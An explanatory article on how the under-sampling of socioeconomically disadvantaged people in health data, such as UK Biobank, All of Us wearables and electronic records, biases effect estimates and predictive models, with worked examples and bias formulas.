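# Under-sampling of socioeconomically disadvantaged people in health data, and how it biases effect estimates and predictive models

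## What under-sampling is and why it can mislead

Health researchers usually work with a sample, and in many health datasets the sample contains too few socioeconomically disadvantaged people, such as those who have low income, little education, little wealth or poor insurance cover, or who live in deprived areas. This is usually called under-sampling. It happens because getting into a dataset takes things that poorer people tend to have less of, such as a fitness watch, an internet connection, free time or a regular doctor. When researchers use the data to estimate the effects of treatments and programmes, or to build models that predict who will fall ill, the results can be wrong for the people who are missing, and an average can be wrong for the whole population. Paik, Hicklen and colleagues (2023), in *Digital Determinants of Health*, use the term "health data poverty" for the position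 of people who cannot benefit from a discovery because the data behind it represent them too poorly.

Suppose 40% of the people a health authority serves are disadvantaged, and in a year 20% of the disadvantaged people and 10% of the advantaged people develop a certain illness. The authority has records on 1,000 people, of whom only 100, or 10%, are disadvantaged. Even if every record is accurate, the expected share of people in the records who fall ill is 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 20% = 11%, while the share in the population is 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 20% = 14%. If the authority serves 100,000 people and plans from these records, it will plan for 11,000 cases, which is 3,000 too few.

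The *target population* is the people the authority wants an answer about, and the *study sample* is the people whose records it has. A group is *under-sampled* when its share of the study sample is smaller than its share of the target population. The *representation ratio*, the sample share divided by the population share, measures the shortfall. For the disadvantaged group the ratio is 10% / 40% = 0.25, because the sample contains 100 disadvantaged people and a proportionate sample would contain 400. The ratio also depends on the target population. For a prosperous district in which 10% of people are disadvantaged, the same 1,000 records would have a ratio of 1, so we can't tell whether a group is under-sampled until we specify the target population.

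### Where the records come from

A *volunteer cohort* is a group of people who have agreed to let researchers examine them and follow their health, often for decades. UK Biobank, one of the best known, invited about 9.2 million people. In *Comparison of Sociodemographic and Health-Related Characteristics of UK Biobank Participants*, Fry, Littlejohns and colleagues (2017) found that 5.5% took part and that these participants tended to live in less deprived areas than non-participants.

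An *electronic health record* (EHR) is the digital record that care providers keep of a patient's visits, tests, diagnoses and treatments. Patients enter this data by receiving care, without having to volunteer. Paik and colleagues point out that poorer people without access to care cannot contribute data.

Data from wearables and phone apps often come from a *bring-your-own-device study*, which includes only people who already own the device. The US research programme All of Us collected Fitbit data from owners and also gave Fitbits to other participants, so the two groups can be compared. *The All of Us Research Program's wearables dataset* (Patten, Preble and colleagues, 2026) reports household incomes under $25,000 a year for 9% of the owners and 23% of the people who received a device. The owners also walked more, with a median of 6,867 steps a day against 5,797. Age may explain some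 of this difference, since the owners were about four years younger on average. Both groups were volunteers, so neither figure describes Americans in general. But a researcher with only the owners' data could not have seen that the other group walked less.

For much of the data from phones, search engines and social media, researchers often cannot identify the population that generated it, according to *Moving From Representativeness Toward Transportability* (Chiolero, 2026). Without knowing that population, they cannot compute a representation ratio.

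### Effects and predictions

The authority might want two different things from its 1,000 records. It might be considering a prevention programme and want to know how many cases the programme would prevent. Or it might want a model that picks out the people likely to fall ill next year. Hernán, Hsu and Healy (2018), in *Data science is science's second chance to get causal inference right*, treat these as separate tasks. A prediction concerns the world as it is; an effect concerns how the world would differ if somebody acted differently. (Plain description, such as counting cases, is a further task on their list.)

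In causal inference, each person has two potential outcomes, Y(1) with the programme and Y(0) without it, and the average effect is the mean of Y(1) − Y(0) over the target population. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person, so researchers compare people who got the programme with people who did not, and they must either randomise or assume that the two groups are otherwise alike. Prediction does not need that assumption. *Causal Inference in Clinical Research* (Bashir, Kebschull and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a smoker's yellow fingertips, which may predict gum disease well even though cleaning them would not improve the gums, as giving up smoking might. Hernán and colleagues make the same point with an algorithm that is very good at predicting which heart-failure patients will die within five years. A previous hospital stay may be a useful predictor of death, but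 that does not mean hospitals should turn patients away.

People easily confuse the tasks, and software can add to the confusion. Sosa and Betancourt (2026) warn in *Statistics in the Age of AI* that an AI system asked who should get a treatment may just name the people at highest risk, although a person's risk and benefit are different quantities. In the example, disadvantaged people run twice the risk of advantaged people, but that alone doesn't determine whether the programme prevents more illness among them. It may prevent more because there is more to prevent, or less, say because it consists of weekday appointments that people on shift work miss.

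Under-sampling distorts an effect estimate when the under-sampled group differs from others on an *effect modifier*, a characteristic with which the size of the effect varies. Suppose the programme prevents three cases per 100 people in both groups. Disadvantage then does not modify the effect, and the average is three whether the groups are mixed 90 to 10 or 60 to 40. Now suppose instead that the programme cuts everyone's risk by a fifth, preventing two cases per 100 advantaged people and four per 100 disadvantaged people. The average number of cases prevented now depends on the mixture, even though the proportional reduction is the same in both groups. Whenever two groups start from different risks, a programme that has any effect must have unequal effects on at least one of these scales, so whether disadvantage modifies the effect depends on how the effect is measured.

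When a sample is not a random draw from the target population, researchers cannot usually expect its average effect to equal the population's, even if they have estimated the effect in the sample correctly (Lesko, Buchanan and colleagues, 2017, *Generalizing Study Results*). The size of the error can be calculated from the gap between disadvantaged people's share of the sample and their share of the population, and the difference between the effect in disadvantaged people and the effect in everyone else.

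A predictive model can go wrong in another way. If the authority's records do not show disadvantage, or anything that correlates with it, a model can do no better than predict an 11% risk for everybody, although 20% of disadvantaged people fall ill. If the records do show it, a model can in principle learn both groups' risks correctly from the same unrepresentative sample, though it has only 100 disadvantaged people from whom to learn the higher risk. Models are usually judged on two metrics, neither of which measures what the programme would achieve: *calibration*, the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies, and the *AUC*, the probability that a model ranks a random person with the outcome above a random person without it (0.5 is chance).

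### What a larger sample fixes

Collecting more data reduces only part of the error in a sample. That part is *random error*, which comes from chance in who is sampled. For the 1,000 records, it is about 1.9 percentage points either way, so the 95% confidence interval around 11% runs from roughly 9% to 13%. With 100,000 records gathered in the same way, it would run from 10.8% to 11.2%.

The true figure is still 14%. The three-percentage-point shortfall is *selection bias*, the error in an estimate for the target population that comes from who got into the sample, and it stays the same at any sample size. A sample of 100 records would have given an interval from about 5% to 17%, which is nearly useless but includes the true figure. The larger samples give narrow intervals that exclude it.

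(Authors do not all use the term this way. *Addressing Selection and Confounding Biases in Dental Claims Data* (2025) reserves "selection bias" for selection on something that the treatment or the outcome may itself have influenced. If an insurance database covers only privately insured patients, its results may be right for them and wrong for the uninsured, and on this usage that is a problem of generalizability. *Methods in causal inference. Part 3* has yet another name, "target population restriction bias". The distinctions help in working out where an error came from. The authority would plan for too few cases under any of the names.)

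The best-documented real case is COVID-19 vaccination in the United States, where researchers could check surveys against official counts of first doses. In *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021) compared three surveys with those counts. One recruited Facebook users and collected about 250,000 responses a week. By May 2021 it overestimated uptake by 17 percentage points, with a margin of error too small to see on a graph. The Axios-Ipsos panel had about 1,000 responses per wave. It recruited by post from a list of addresses and gave tablets and internet access to people without internet at home. Its error in mid-May was 4.2 points, and its intervals contained the official figure in 10 of 11 waves.

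Under-sampling of less-educated adults was part of the problem. Adults with no more than a high-school education made up 39% of the adult population but 19% of the Facebook respondents in a March 2021 wave, a representation ratio of about 0.5, and they were less likely to have been vaccinated. A small sample did not by itself make a survey accurate, since two of three other small or medium-sized surveys that the team checked also missed the official figure.

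Bradley and colleagues explain the size of the error with an identity that holds for any sample average:

error = ρ × √((N − n) / n) × σ

Here N is the size of the population, n is the size of the sample, and σ is the standard deviation of the outcome in the population. The remaining term, ρ, is the correlation, across everyone in the population, between being in the sample and having the outcome. Random sampling keeps ρ tiny, around 1/√N, which is why small random samples work. When people select themselves, ρ can be larger, and even a small correlation can cause a large error. With 255 million adults and 250,000 responses, the square-root term is about 32, and σ is about 0.5 when half the population has had the vaccine, so a correlation of 0.01 is enough for an error of 16 percentage points. Recruiting more people in the same way does not help, because ρ rises as the square-root term falls.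 In April 2021, a simple random sample of fewer than ten people would have been as accurate as the 250,000 weekly responses.

*Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2024) compares two surveys in India and reports that the larger one was less accurate. It had a median of 25,000 responses and an average error of 37%, while the smaller one had a median of 2,700 responses and an average error of 14%.

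Better analysis of the same records cannot correct the authority's estimate either. Imagine a second population in which only 10% of people are disadvantaged. A representative sample of 1,000 people from it would look exactly like the authority's sample. The true risk is 11% in this second population and 14% in the authority's, but no one could tell from the records which population they came from. Sosa and Betancourt prove more generally that if two states of the world produce the same distribution of data but differ in the quantity of interest, no method can converge on the right answer in both, however much data or computing power is available. The method would have to converge on two different numbers given identical data. The authority therefore needs information from another source, such as a census showing that 40% of the population is disadvantaged.

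A larger sample does help a researcher who analyzes the groups separately. With 100 disadvantaged people, the margin of error on their 20% risk is about plus or minus 8 points. With the 400 in a proportional sample it would be about 4, and with the 10,000 in a lopsided sample of 100,000 it would be under 1. But the larger sample helps only if the disadvantaged people in it resemble those left out. Google Research's *SensorFM*, a model for interpreting wearable data, was trained on data from five million users of Fitbit and Pixel devices. At that scale, even a badly under-sampled group may number in the hundreds of thousands, but it includes only people who have one of these devices.

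### From a gap to an error

Under-sampling does not make every estimate or model built from a dataset wrong, so anyone claiming an error has to show it in each case. For example, the authority's 1,000 records give the wrong overall risk, but they give the right risk for each group if the 100 disadvantaged people are typical of their group.

Epidemiologists have disagreed about how much unrepresentative samples matter when estimating effects. In 2013 Kenneth Rothman and two colleagues argued that researchers should avoid representative samples, since studying several unrepresentative ones can reveal effects that pooling would hide. Sikorski, Gebharter and Osimani (2025), in *Redefining Representativeness of a Sample in Causal Terms*, reply that this argument conflates two purposes. A researcher who wants to learn how an effect varies between groups needs plenty of people in each, so 500 advantaged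 and 500 disadvantaged people would serve better than 600 and 400, even if the latter matched the population. Estimating the average effect in the population requires either the right mixture of people or a way to correct for the wrong one. Even then, on their account, only characteristics that could alter the effect need the same distribution in the sample as in the population, which would exclude traits such as eye colour.

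The sceptics have good examples. IARC, the World Health Organization's cancer research agency, cites the classic study of smoking and lung cancer in British doctors, who were not representative of the country, and cautions against assuming selection bias just because a study did not sample the general population at random. *Impact of quitline services on tobacco cessation*, a study of telephone support for smokers, found that people lost before the seven-month follow-up differed from those who stayed, but that this did not affect the quit rates. The paper criticises the many studies that allege selection bias from differences in participation alone.

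*Writing a discussion section* gives a sensible way to judge the size and direction of the bias. A large bias is unlikely if the effect depends only weakly on age, or if the mean age is 54 in the sample and 52 in the population. If the sample is much older, the direction of the bias depends on whether the effect grows or shrinks with age, so researchers who disagree about that will draw opposite conclusions from the same data.

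A representation ratio of 0.25 can still be harmful, and is a reason to check whether the effect, or the model's accuracy, differs for the missing people. A ratio of 1 does not guarantee an accurate estimate. The US Census Bureau's Household Pulse survey, which Bradley and colleagues also examined, weighted its answers so that adults with no more than a high-school education counted for 39% of the total, matching their share of the adult population. It still overestimated vaccine uptake in May 2021 by 14 percentage points.

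## Finding who is missing from a dataset and why

To find out who is missing, a researcher first defines a countable target population by age range, place and date. The researcher then chooses a measure of disadvantage recorded in both the dataset and a *benchmark*, which is a census or good survey of that population, and uses the two sources to compute the representation ratio. Counting how many people in each group dropped out at each step between the population and the final analysis shows where the gap arose. If poorer people never received an invitation, researchers can invite them, but if a data-cleaning rule removed them, their data may still be available.

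The choice of benchmark can greatly change how under-represented a group appears. In UK Biobank, 94.6% of participants were white. Fry and colleagues compared this with two censuses of England, Wales and Scotland, in which 94.5% (2001) and 91.3% (2011) of people aged 40 to 69 were white. In *Reweighting UK Biobank corrects for pervasive selection bias due to volunteering*, van Alten, Domingue and colleagues (2024) limited the 2011 census to people of eligible age who lived near one of the study's 22 assessment centres, most of which were in cities, and 88.8% of this group were white. The representation ratio for people who were not white is therefore 0.98, 0.62 or 0.48, depending on the benchmark. The third benchmark is the best one here, because UK Biobank invited only people who lived near a centre.

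### Counting the losses

Suppose the health authority got its 1,000 records by inviting 10,000 residents who were representative of its population. To be included, residents had to enrol, link a device or a health record, and supply enough data. The authority then dropped people with incomplete answers.

| Step | Disadvantaged people | Everyone else | Disadvantaged share | Representation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
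| Invited | 4,000 | 6,000 | 40% | 1.00 |
| Enrolled | 400 | 1,600 | 20% | 0.50 |
| Linked a device or record | 200 | 1,200 | 14% | 0.36 |
| Supplied enough data | 125 | 1,000 | 11% | 0.28 |
| Included in the analysis | 100 | 900 | 10% | 0.25 |

Comparing the proportion of each group that got through each step shows where disadvantaged people were lost. The gap was largest at enrolment, where 10% of the disadvantaged people and 27% of the others got through, so a disadvantaged person had 0.375 times the others' chance. At the later steps the relative chances were 0.67, 0.75 and 0.89. Multiplying the four numbers gives 1/6, so a disadvantaged person was one-sixth as likely as someone in the other group to reach the analysis (2.5% against 15%).

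This relative chance is lower than the representation ratio of 0.25 because the ratio compares disadvantaged people with the whole population, which includes them. A researcher without counts for the separate steps can still calculate the relative chance by dividing the odds of disadvantage in the sample (100/900) by the odds in the population (40/60).

A flow diagram that started with the 1,125 people who had enough data, and gave only one total per step, would hide nearly all of this. STROBE, the checklist that many journals ask researchers to follow when reporting observational studies, calls for the number of people at each stage and suggests a diagram. *Reporting of equity in observational epidemiology* points out that it contains no guidance on equity. During the pandemic, *Improving Social Justice in COVID-19 Health Research* offered interim guidance and listed 14 areas of the checklist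 that needed more detail. A full extension, STROBE-Equity, is in preparation. Its global survey and consensus work were still in review in early 2026, according to *Evaluating the perceived outcome and impact of an integrated knowledge translation approach*. Researchers can already split an ordinary flow diagram by a measure of disadvantage, which only takes an extra column.

### Choosing a measure of disadvantage

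Many studies use an *area index*, which gives everyone in a neighbourhood the same score. The Townsend index, common in Britain, combines an area's rates of unemployment, overcrowding, households without a car, and households that don't own their home. The US Area Deprivation Index combines 17 census variables on income, education, households and housing. An area index requires only an address, so researchers can score even people who never replied to them. Fry and colleagues had Townsend scores and other basic details for 8.76 million of the 9.24 million people UK Biobank invited, but knew almost nothing else about those who did not take part.

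Area deprivation indices misclassify poor people in prosperous areas and prosperous people in poor ones, and they misclassify more people when the areas are larger. All of Us gives researchers a deprivation index for the first three digits of a participant's ZIP code, an area that can hold hundreds of thousands of people. In *A composite socioeconomic deprivation index from All of Us survey data*, Gupta, Lam and colleagues (2024) built an individual index for about 203,000 participants from their answers about education, employment, insurance, housing and income. Its correlation with the area index was 0.28, so the area index accounts for about 8% of the variation in individual deprivation.

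The choice between the two indices can reverse a finding. Gupta and colleagues tested each index against 1,755 health conditions. Greater deprivation was associated with higher rates of 661 conditions and lower rates of 309 on the individual index, but with higher rates of only 181 and lower rates of 664 on the area index. A researcher using only the area index might conclude that deprivation is usually associated with better health.

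Using an area index can also exclude people from an analysis. To protect privacy, All of Us withholds area data for places with few inhabitants. *Demographic and Socioeconomic Factors Associated with Fitbit Ownership* (Carrier and Navalta, 2026) analysed participants by the income of their area and had to leave out 27,133 people, including all 8,973 who gave their race as American Indian or Alaska Native.

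*Household income* is closer to what most people mean by disadvantage, and in Gupta and colleagues' data it had the strongest correlations with the other individual measures. But it leaves out savings, debts and household size, so a retired couple with a paid-off house can look poorer than a young family in difficulty. Some people also decline to answer. In the All of Us wearables data, Patten and colleagues had no income figure for 5.6% of people who used their own Fitbit and 7.4% of people to whom the programme gave one. If poorer people are more likely to skip the question, the income figures will understate their share.

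*Insurance* matters because in some countries it determines who can get care. In the United States, Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes, is a fairly good sign of disadvantage. Being insured is only weak evidence of advantage, since most people are insured and nearly everyone over 65 qualifies for Medicare whatever their income. In countries where everyone has public cover, such as Britain, insurance status doesn't distinguish rich from poor.

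*Housing* measures are usually simple, such as whether someone owns or rents. Censuses record this, so a benchmark is easy to find, but comparisons have to allow for age because older people are more likely to own their homes. Researchers also build indices from property records, such as the one used to test an asthma model. These score each home separately instead of averaging over neighbours, but they need an address that matches a property, and people who are homeless or move often may not have one.

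No single measure can replace all the others. Correlations among the five measures that Gupta and colleagues combined ranged from 0.17 (employment and insurance) to 0.61 (education and income). It is sensible to compute representation ratios with at least two measures, including one at the individual level, and to report the results from each if they disagree.

Sometimes the dataset contains no individual measure of socioeconomic position. *Primary Care EHR data on Social Determinants of Health*, a comparison of nine countries including the Philippines, Taiwan and the UK, concluded that all nine want to collect social data in health records but none does so systematically. *Potential bias and lack of generalizability in electronic health record data* reports that where such data are collected, they are missing more often for people with greater needs. Researchers without individual data may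 have to use an area index, despite its faults.

### UK Biobank

UK Biobank is a useful example because its organisers knew something about the people who did not join. Between 2006 and 2010, they invited 9.2 million people aged 40 to 69 who were registered with the National Health Service and lived within about 25 miles of an assessment centre. Of these, 503,317 (5.5%) joined. People who were not registered or lived too far away could not be invited.

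Fry and colleagues made the first full comparison of UK Biobank participants with the people invited and with the general population. In the least deprived areas, 8.3% of the people invited took part, compared with 3.1% in the most deprived areas. Age made a similar difference, with 9% of people aged 60 or over joining, compared with 3% of those aged 40 to 44. Participation also varied by region, from 9.6% in South West England to 4.3% in West Scotland.

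The comparison by van Alten and colleagues allows a finer breakdown because the census and UK Biobank included many of the same questions. The table gives the shares van Alten and colleagues reported for the eligible population and for participants, along with the representation ratio and relative chance of joining calculated from those shares.

| Group | Eligible population | UK Biobank | Representation ratio | Chance of joining relative to everyone else |
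|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does not own a home | 26.4% | 10.1% | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Unemployed | 3.3% | 1.6% | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Unable to work (incapacitated) | 6.9% | 3.3% | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| Reports poor health | 9.3% | 4.4% | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Has no degree | 72.2% | 66.4% | 0.92 | 0.76 |

UK Biobank looks almost representative by education, with a ratio of 0.92, but very unrepresentative by housing. Part of this contrast comes from the arithmetic. People without degrees make up most of the population, and the ratio for such a large group tends to stay near 1 even when its members are considerably less likely to join. They joined at about three-quarters of the rate of graduates, and for a group this large, that relative chance is more informative than the ratio. Even by relative chance, though, the gap is much wider for housing than for education.

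Some of the housing gap could be due to age, since participants were about three and a half years older than the eligible population on average. Fry and colleagues provide a partial check, because they compared people aged 50 to 64 with people of the same age in the 2001 census for England and Wales. In that age group, 5.8% of participants rented from a council or another social landlord, against 13.1% in the census. The ratio is 0.44, so age is not the main explanation. (The census was several years old by the time UK Biobank began recruiting, so the exact figure deserves some caution.)

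Not every difference one might expect turned up. People who lived alone made up 18.5% of participants and 18.1% of the eligible population.

The reasons people stayed away are harder to identify. Taking part meant travelling to an assessment centre, which took time and may have cost a day's wages, and people in poor health may have found the journey difficult. These are reasonable guesses, but comparing those who joined with those who did not can't confirm them.

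Many participants are also missing from data collected after they joined. *Health-related quality of life in the UK Biobank* used a later questionnaire about pain, which had a response rate of about 51% and was answered by 167,199 people. That is a third of the participants and 1.8% of those originally invited to join UK Biobank. A researcher who uses the pain data but checks only the make-up of the full cohort will overlook this large loss. Van Alten and colleagues reweighted the cohort, but their weights account only for who joined, not for who answered later questionnaires.

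### Devices and apps

Studies that use phones and watches can lose people at additional steps, because participants must own or receive a device, agree to share its data, and keep using it. *Participant Contributions to Person-Generated Health Data Research Using Mobile Devices* (Song, Ashton and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 45 original studies of this kind. Of the 28 that reported who owned the devices, 21 relied on devices that participants already had. The other 17 did not report ownership, so readers can't tell whether people had to own a device to take part.

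Ownership of wearable devices depends heavily on income. Carrier and Navalta cite a national US survey of 4,551 people in which those with household incomes above $75,000 were 2.6 times as likely to use a wearable as those with incomes below $20,000. They also cite a survey of patients in Duke University's health system, in which 64% of full-time workers owned a wearable, compared with 53% of people whose disability kept them from working.

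The All of Us wearables data show similar differences between people who brought their own Fitbit and those who received one. Besides the income gap described earlier, Patten and colleagues report that 69% of people with their own device had a college or advanced degree, compared with 56% of those who received one. Serious difficulty walking or climbing stairs affected 7.7% of people with their own device and 15.8% of those who received one, which matters a lot if the outcome is a step count. Inadequate access to healthcare was common in both groups, at 33% and 43% respectively.

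Researchers who combine the Fitbit data with other information will lose many of these people again. More than 59,000 participants shared Fitbit data, but only 25,877 had also supplied health records, physical measurements, genetic data and answers to the surveys, including the one on social circumstances.

Carrier and Navalta studied a larger group, the 633,547 All of Us participants with complete demographic data, and counted anyone with a Fitbit record as an owner. By this measure, 8.3% of all participants, 10.3% of white participants and 4.1% of Black participants owned a Fitbit. The relation with income is harder to interpret. Owners lived in slightly richer areas, with an average median household income of $65,999 against $64,848 for everyone else. But when Carrier and Navalta also accounted for each area's poverty, education, insurance and vacant housing, every extra $10,000 of area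 income was associated with 12.5% lower odds of owning a Fitbit. Among Black participants, the same increase was associated with about 8% higher odds.

These data do not show that richer Americans are generally less likely to own a wearable. The dataset mixes people who bought a Fitbit with people who got one free, and contains nothing to tell them apart. The free devices went to groups that research usually under-represents, including poorer people, which would raise ownership in poorer areas. Richer people may also prefer an Apple Watch, which this study did not count. The income figures are also for very large areas rather than individuals.

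Carrier and Navalta suggest that the free devices may also help explain the reversal among Black participants. This is hard to follow, since giving devices to poorer people should make the relation with income more negative, not less. The counts in Patten and colleagues make the suggestion even harder to follow, because 55% of Black participants with activity data had received their device from the programme, against 33% of white participants. Perhaps the programme invited Black participants at all incomes, but white participants mainly when they were poor or under-represented in some other way, which would produce a negative relation with income among white participants only. Neither paper tests this, and for now the reversal is best treated as a warning that a single income figure for a whole dataset can be wrong for a group within it.

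#### Wearing the device

People who own a wearable device are missing from its data whenever they don't wear it. In *Population differences in wearable device wear time*, Hurwitz, Connelly and colleagues (2026) measured how much 11,901 All of Us participants wore the Fitbits they already owned. The group was well off, in that 39% had an advanced degree and about 6% had household incomes under $25,000. Even within this group, people with higher incomes and more education wore their devices on more days and for longer each day. The share of days on which people wore their devices was 6.5 percentage points higher among those with health insurance than among those without it, but this estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 2.4 to 10.7) because only 148 participants were uninsured.

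Differences like these matter because researchers often discard days on which a participant wore the device for less than 10 hours. The rule comes from national surveys of physical activity, where it helps ensure that each day's data fairly represent a person's movement. Hurwitz and colleagues applied it to data from people with and without major depression. It removed 74.4% of the days from people with major depression and 20.9% of the days from the others. As a result, the share of all days that came from people with major depression fell from 11.8% to 4.2%.

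These figures show how a routine cleaning rule can shrink a group that wears its devices less. Poorer people in this study wore theirs less, but the figures concern illness, not income, so they do not measure the loss among poorer people.

There is also reason to be careful with the size of the depression figure. Participants who reported depressive symptoms in a survey wore their Fitbits on 6 percentage points fewer days than people without symptoms. For participants diagnosed with major depression, the difference was 60 points. Hurwitz and colleagues attribute this to more severe illness, but the difference is ten times as large, and the way they selected or counted the days may also have contributed. They also inferred wear time from the hours in which the device recorded steps, so an afternoon spent sitting still could be counted as time with the device off. That problem would affect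 any group with limited mobility.

#### A programme that reached deprived areas

Digital data can over-sample deprived areas. *Area deprivation levels of members of a fully digital diabetes prevention program* (Pickus, Lockwood and Graham, 2025) compared members of a US phone-app coaching programme with US adults who had the same type of insurance. Among the 41,375 members with commercial insurance, 19.2% lived in the most deprived fifth of areas, against 13.2% of comparable adults, a representation ratio of 1.45. Among the 844 members with Medicaid, the figures were 50.0% and 26.6%, a ratio of 1.88.

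All three authors work for Lark Health, the company that runs the programme, and the comparison somewhat favours the programme. It admits people at high risk of diabetes, who are more common in deprived areas, while the benchmark includes adults at any risk. A benchmark of high-risk adults would give lower ratios. The Medicaid members came from seven states and Washington, D.C., but the Medicaid benchmark covered the whole country. The study used an area index, so it can't show whether the members themselves were poor.

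The programme over-sampled deprived areas at enrolment. The scales it gave members may have helped, because they send in weights over the mobile network, so members did not need an internet connection at home. But about 70% of the commercially insured members and 62% of the Medicaid members had a usable starting weight from the scales, so an analysis of weight loss would start with a different group from the one that enrolled.

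### Missing and thin health records

People who can't get care because of cost, lack of insurance or distance from a clinic may have no health record at all. Those who do get care enter a research dataset only if the place that treated them contributes its records. Someone who rarely sees a doctor will have a thin record, as will someone with *fragmented care*, who goes to several clinics that don't share information. Researchers can easily mistake a thin record for good health because it contains few diagnoses. In *Incompleteness of Electronic Health Records* (2024), Conderino and colleagues found that records were less reliable for patients who had delayed care or had trouble paying for it, and often lacked conditions that the patients themselves reported.

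In poorer countries, clinics may be unable to keep full records. The review *Health Information Exchange* cites work in which lack of training, electricity and internet access were common obstacles. Gavi's *Smarter healthcare, unequal outcomes?*, published in November 2026, reports that in southern Africa rural patients may have little access to care, and those who move between facilities or provinces can end up with incomplete histories because the computer systems are not connected. The article describes how these gaps arise but doesn't estimate how many patients are missing as a result. It also reports that by December 2024 a South African programme to reach people outside ordinary clinics had screened more than 450,000 people for tuberculosis from 33 mobile clinics, using AI to help read chest X-rays.

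The best recent numbers come from the United States, where researchers can compare health records with insurance claims, the bills that providers send to insurers. Claims cover every provider that bills the insurer, so they can show care missing from one provider's records. *Investigation into EHR data coverage in the All of Us Research Program* (Yang, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) matched All of Us participants to a commercial claims database covering more than 80% of Americans.

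The study started with 472,877 participants. The researchers could not create a unique identifier for 18,761 of them and found no claims for another 23,313. A further 808 matched but were not in the research database. The largest loss came next, because 178,331 people, 41.5% of those who remained, had no health record data in All of Us. About 5,500 more had no usable address. That left 246,128 people, 52% of the original number.

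The people without health record data had received care, and their claims contained an average of 83 days of care and 90 diagnosis codes each. Yang and colleagues explain that some had not given permission to share their records, some had joined online with no provider attached, and others' records had not yet arrived. An empty record in a research dataset can therefore result from a problem with consent or data transfer, so researchers shouldn't assume that the person never saw a doctor.

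Yang and colleagues compared the sample before and after these exclusions and found no major differences in age, gender, race or ethnicity. They did not compare income or education, so they can't rule out that the exclusions removed a larger share of poorer people. An extra column in the flow diagram would fill this kind of gap.

Among people who had health records, the records of those with lower incomes and less education captured less of the care shown in their claims. People on Medicaid had the most consistent shortfall. The analysis adjusted for age and a long list of illnesses, but it measured the gap as a difference in the number of entries, so people who use a lot of care could show a larger gap even if the same fraction of their care was missing.

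Unexpectedly, rural participants had fuller records than people in cities, probably because city dwellers have more providers and spread their care among them. Distance may keep people out of a dataset, but it doesn't seem to make records less complete for those who are included. People without insurance also appeared to have fuller records than people with private insurance, but this is most likely an artefact of the benchmark, since a claims database contains little or nothing about care that no insurer paid for. Relying on claims to find missing care would therefore overlook the uninsured.

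The area index performed poorly here too. After the model accounted for individual income and education, people in the most deprived quarter of areas had slightly fuller records of visits, diagnoses and procedures than people in the least deprived quarter. If Yang and colleagues had relied on the area index alone, they could have missed the shortfall among poorer individuals.

Lee, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Develop and validate a fair machine learning model*, estimated how much of each patient's care a network of health records contained by dividing the number of visits and hospital stays in the records by the number in insurance claims. The average was 20% for Medicaid patients in Florida and 31% for commercially insured patients in Louisiana. Both figures are probably too high, because the study left out patients who had nothing in the records. The difference between them may not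 be due to insurance, since the two groups also differed in state, period and record network. Earlier studies cited in the paper found averages of 27% in Massachusetts and 26% in North Carolina, so incomplete records are normal in American data and not limited to the poor.

Health records that capture less of a patient's care miss more of their illness. Lee and colleagues scored each patient on the Charlson index, which adds up points for serious long-term conditions, using the health records alone and using the records and claims together. Among Florida patients, the records-only score averaged 2.24 points lower than the combined score when the records captured less than 10% of a patient's care, and 0.34 points lower when they captured at least 80%.

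Keeping only patients with reasonably complete records can reduce errors but make the sample less representative. Lee and colleagues found that 30% capture was enough to bring the errors in 42 common conditions and medicines down to an acceptable level, but only 24% of the Florida patients met that standard. Hispanic patients made up 26% of the group before the cutoff was applied and 19% afterward.

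## Judging whether the gap biases an effect estimate

Whether a low representation ratio makes an estimated effect wrong depends on how differently the treatment or programme works for the people who are missing.

Suppose the health authority's prevention programme lowers the risk of illness by 4 percentage points in advantaged people, from 10% to 6%, but by only 1 point in disadvantaged people, from 20% to 19%, because many of them work shifts and miss the appointments. Disadvantaged people make up 40% of the population, so the average effect in the population is 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.8 points. They make up only 10% of the records, so even a flawless comparison within the records gives 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 1 = 3.7 points. If the authority gives the programme to 100,000 people, it will expect to prevent 3,700 cases but will prevent 2,800.

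### A formula for the bias

Write *s* for the disadvantaged share of the sample and *p* for their share of the population. Write *D* for the effect in disadvantaged people and *A* for the effect in advantaged people. Then:

sample effect = sD + (1 − s)A = A + s(D − A)

population effect = pD + (1 − p)A = A + p(D − A)

bias = sample effect − population effect = (s − p) × (D − A)

For the authority, the bias is (0.1 − 0.4) × (1 − 4) = 0.9 points. The bias is zero if either bracket is zero, which happens when the records have the two groups in the right proportions or when the programme has the same effect in both groups.

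When disadvantaged people are under-sampled, the first bracket is negative. The sample then overstates the average benefit if disadvantaged people gain less than others, and understates it if they gain more.

Seamans, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Generalizability of Subgroup Effects*, quote an equivalent formula that Cole and Stuart derived in 2010. It looks different because it uses each group's chance of selection, but it can be rearranged to contain the representation ratio *r*:

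bias = p × (r − 1) × (D − A)

With p = 0.4 and r = 0.25, this again gives a bias of 0.9 points. If disadvantaged people were only 4% of the population, the same ratio and effects would give a bias of only 0.09 points. Severe under-sampling of a small group can therefore make any analysis of that group unreliable while barely changing the overall average.

In UK Biobank, the share of people who do not own their home is 16.3 percentage points lower among participants than in the eligible population. If a treatment worked 3 percentage points less well for non-owners, the estimated average effect would be about half a point too high. The gap for people without a degree is 5.8 points, so the same difference in effect would cause an error of less than 0.2 points.

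*A Review of Generalizability and Transportability* (Degtiar and Rose, 2021) lists three conditions that together bias a study's estimate of the average treatment effect: people differ in their chance of joining the study, they differ in how much the treatment helps them, and the two are correlated. The bias equals the covariance between a person's chance of being sampled and the treatment's effect on that person, divided by the average chance of being sampled. A study can therefore miss many people who respond unusually and still get the average right, provided the unusually good and unusually poor responders it misses offset each other.

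The two-group formula also assumes that the disadvantaged people in the sample respond like those outside it. Suppose that the 100 disadvantaged people in the records mostly have regular hours and gain 3 points, while disadvantaged people as a whole gain 1. The average gain in the records would then be 3.9. A researcher who used the formula would see a difference of only 1 point between the groups, subtract 0.3, and report 3.6, although the true figure is still 2.8.

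Seamans and colleagues simulated a similar problem, in which researchers know about one effect modifier but not another. Leaving out a characteristic that modified the effect across the whole population caused large errors, while leaving out one that mattered only within the group defined by the known modifier added little error. The second result depends on the size of that group, which was only 15% of the simulated population. If the group had made up 40%, the same omission would have added nearly three times as much error.

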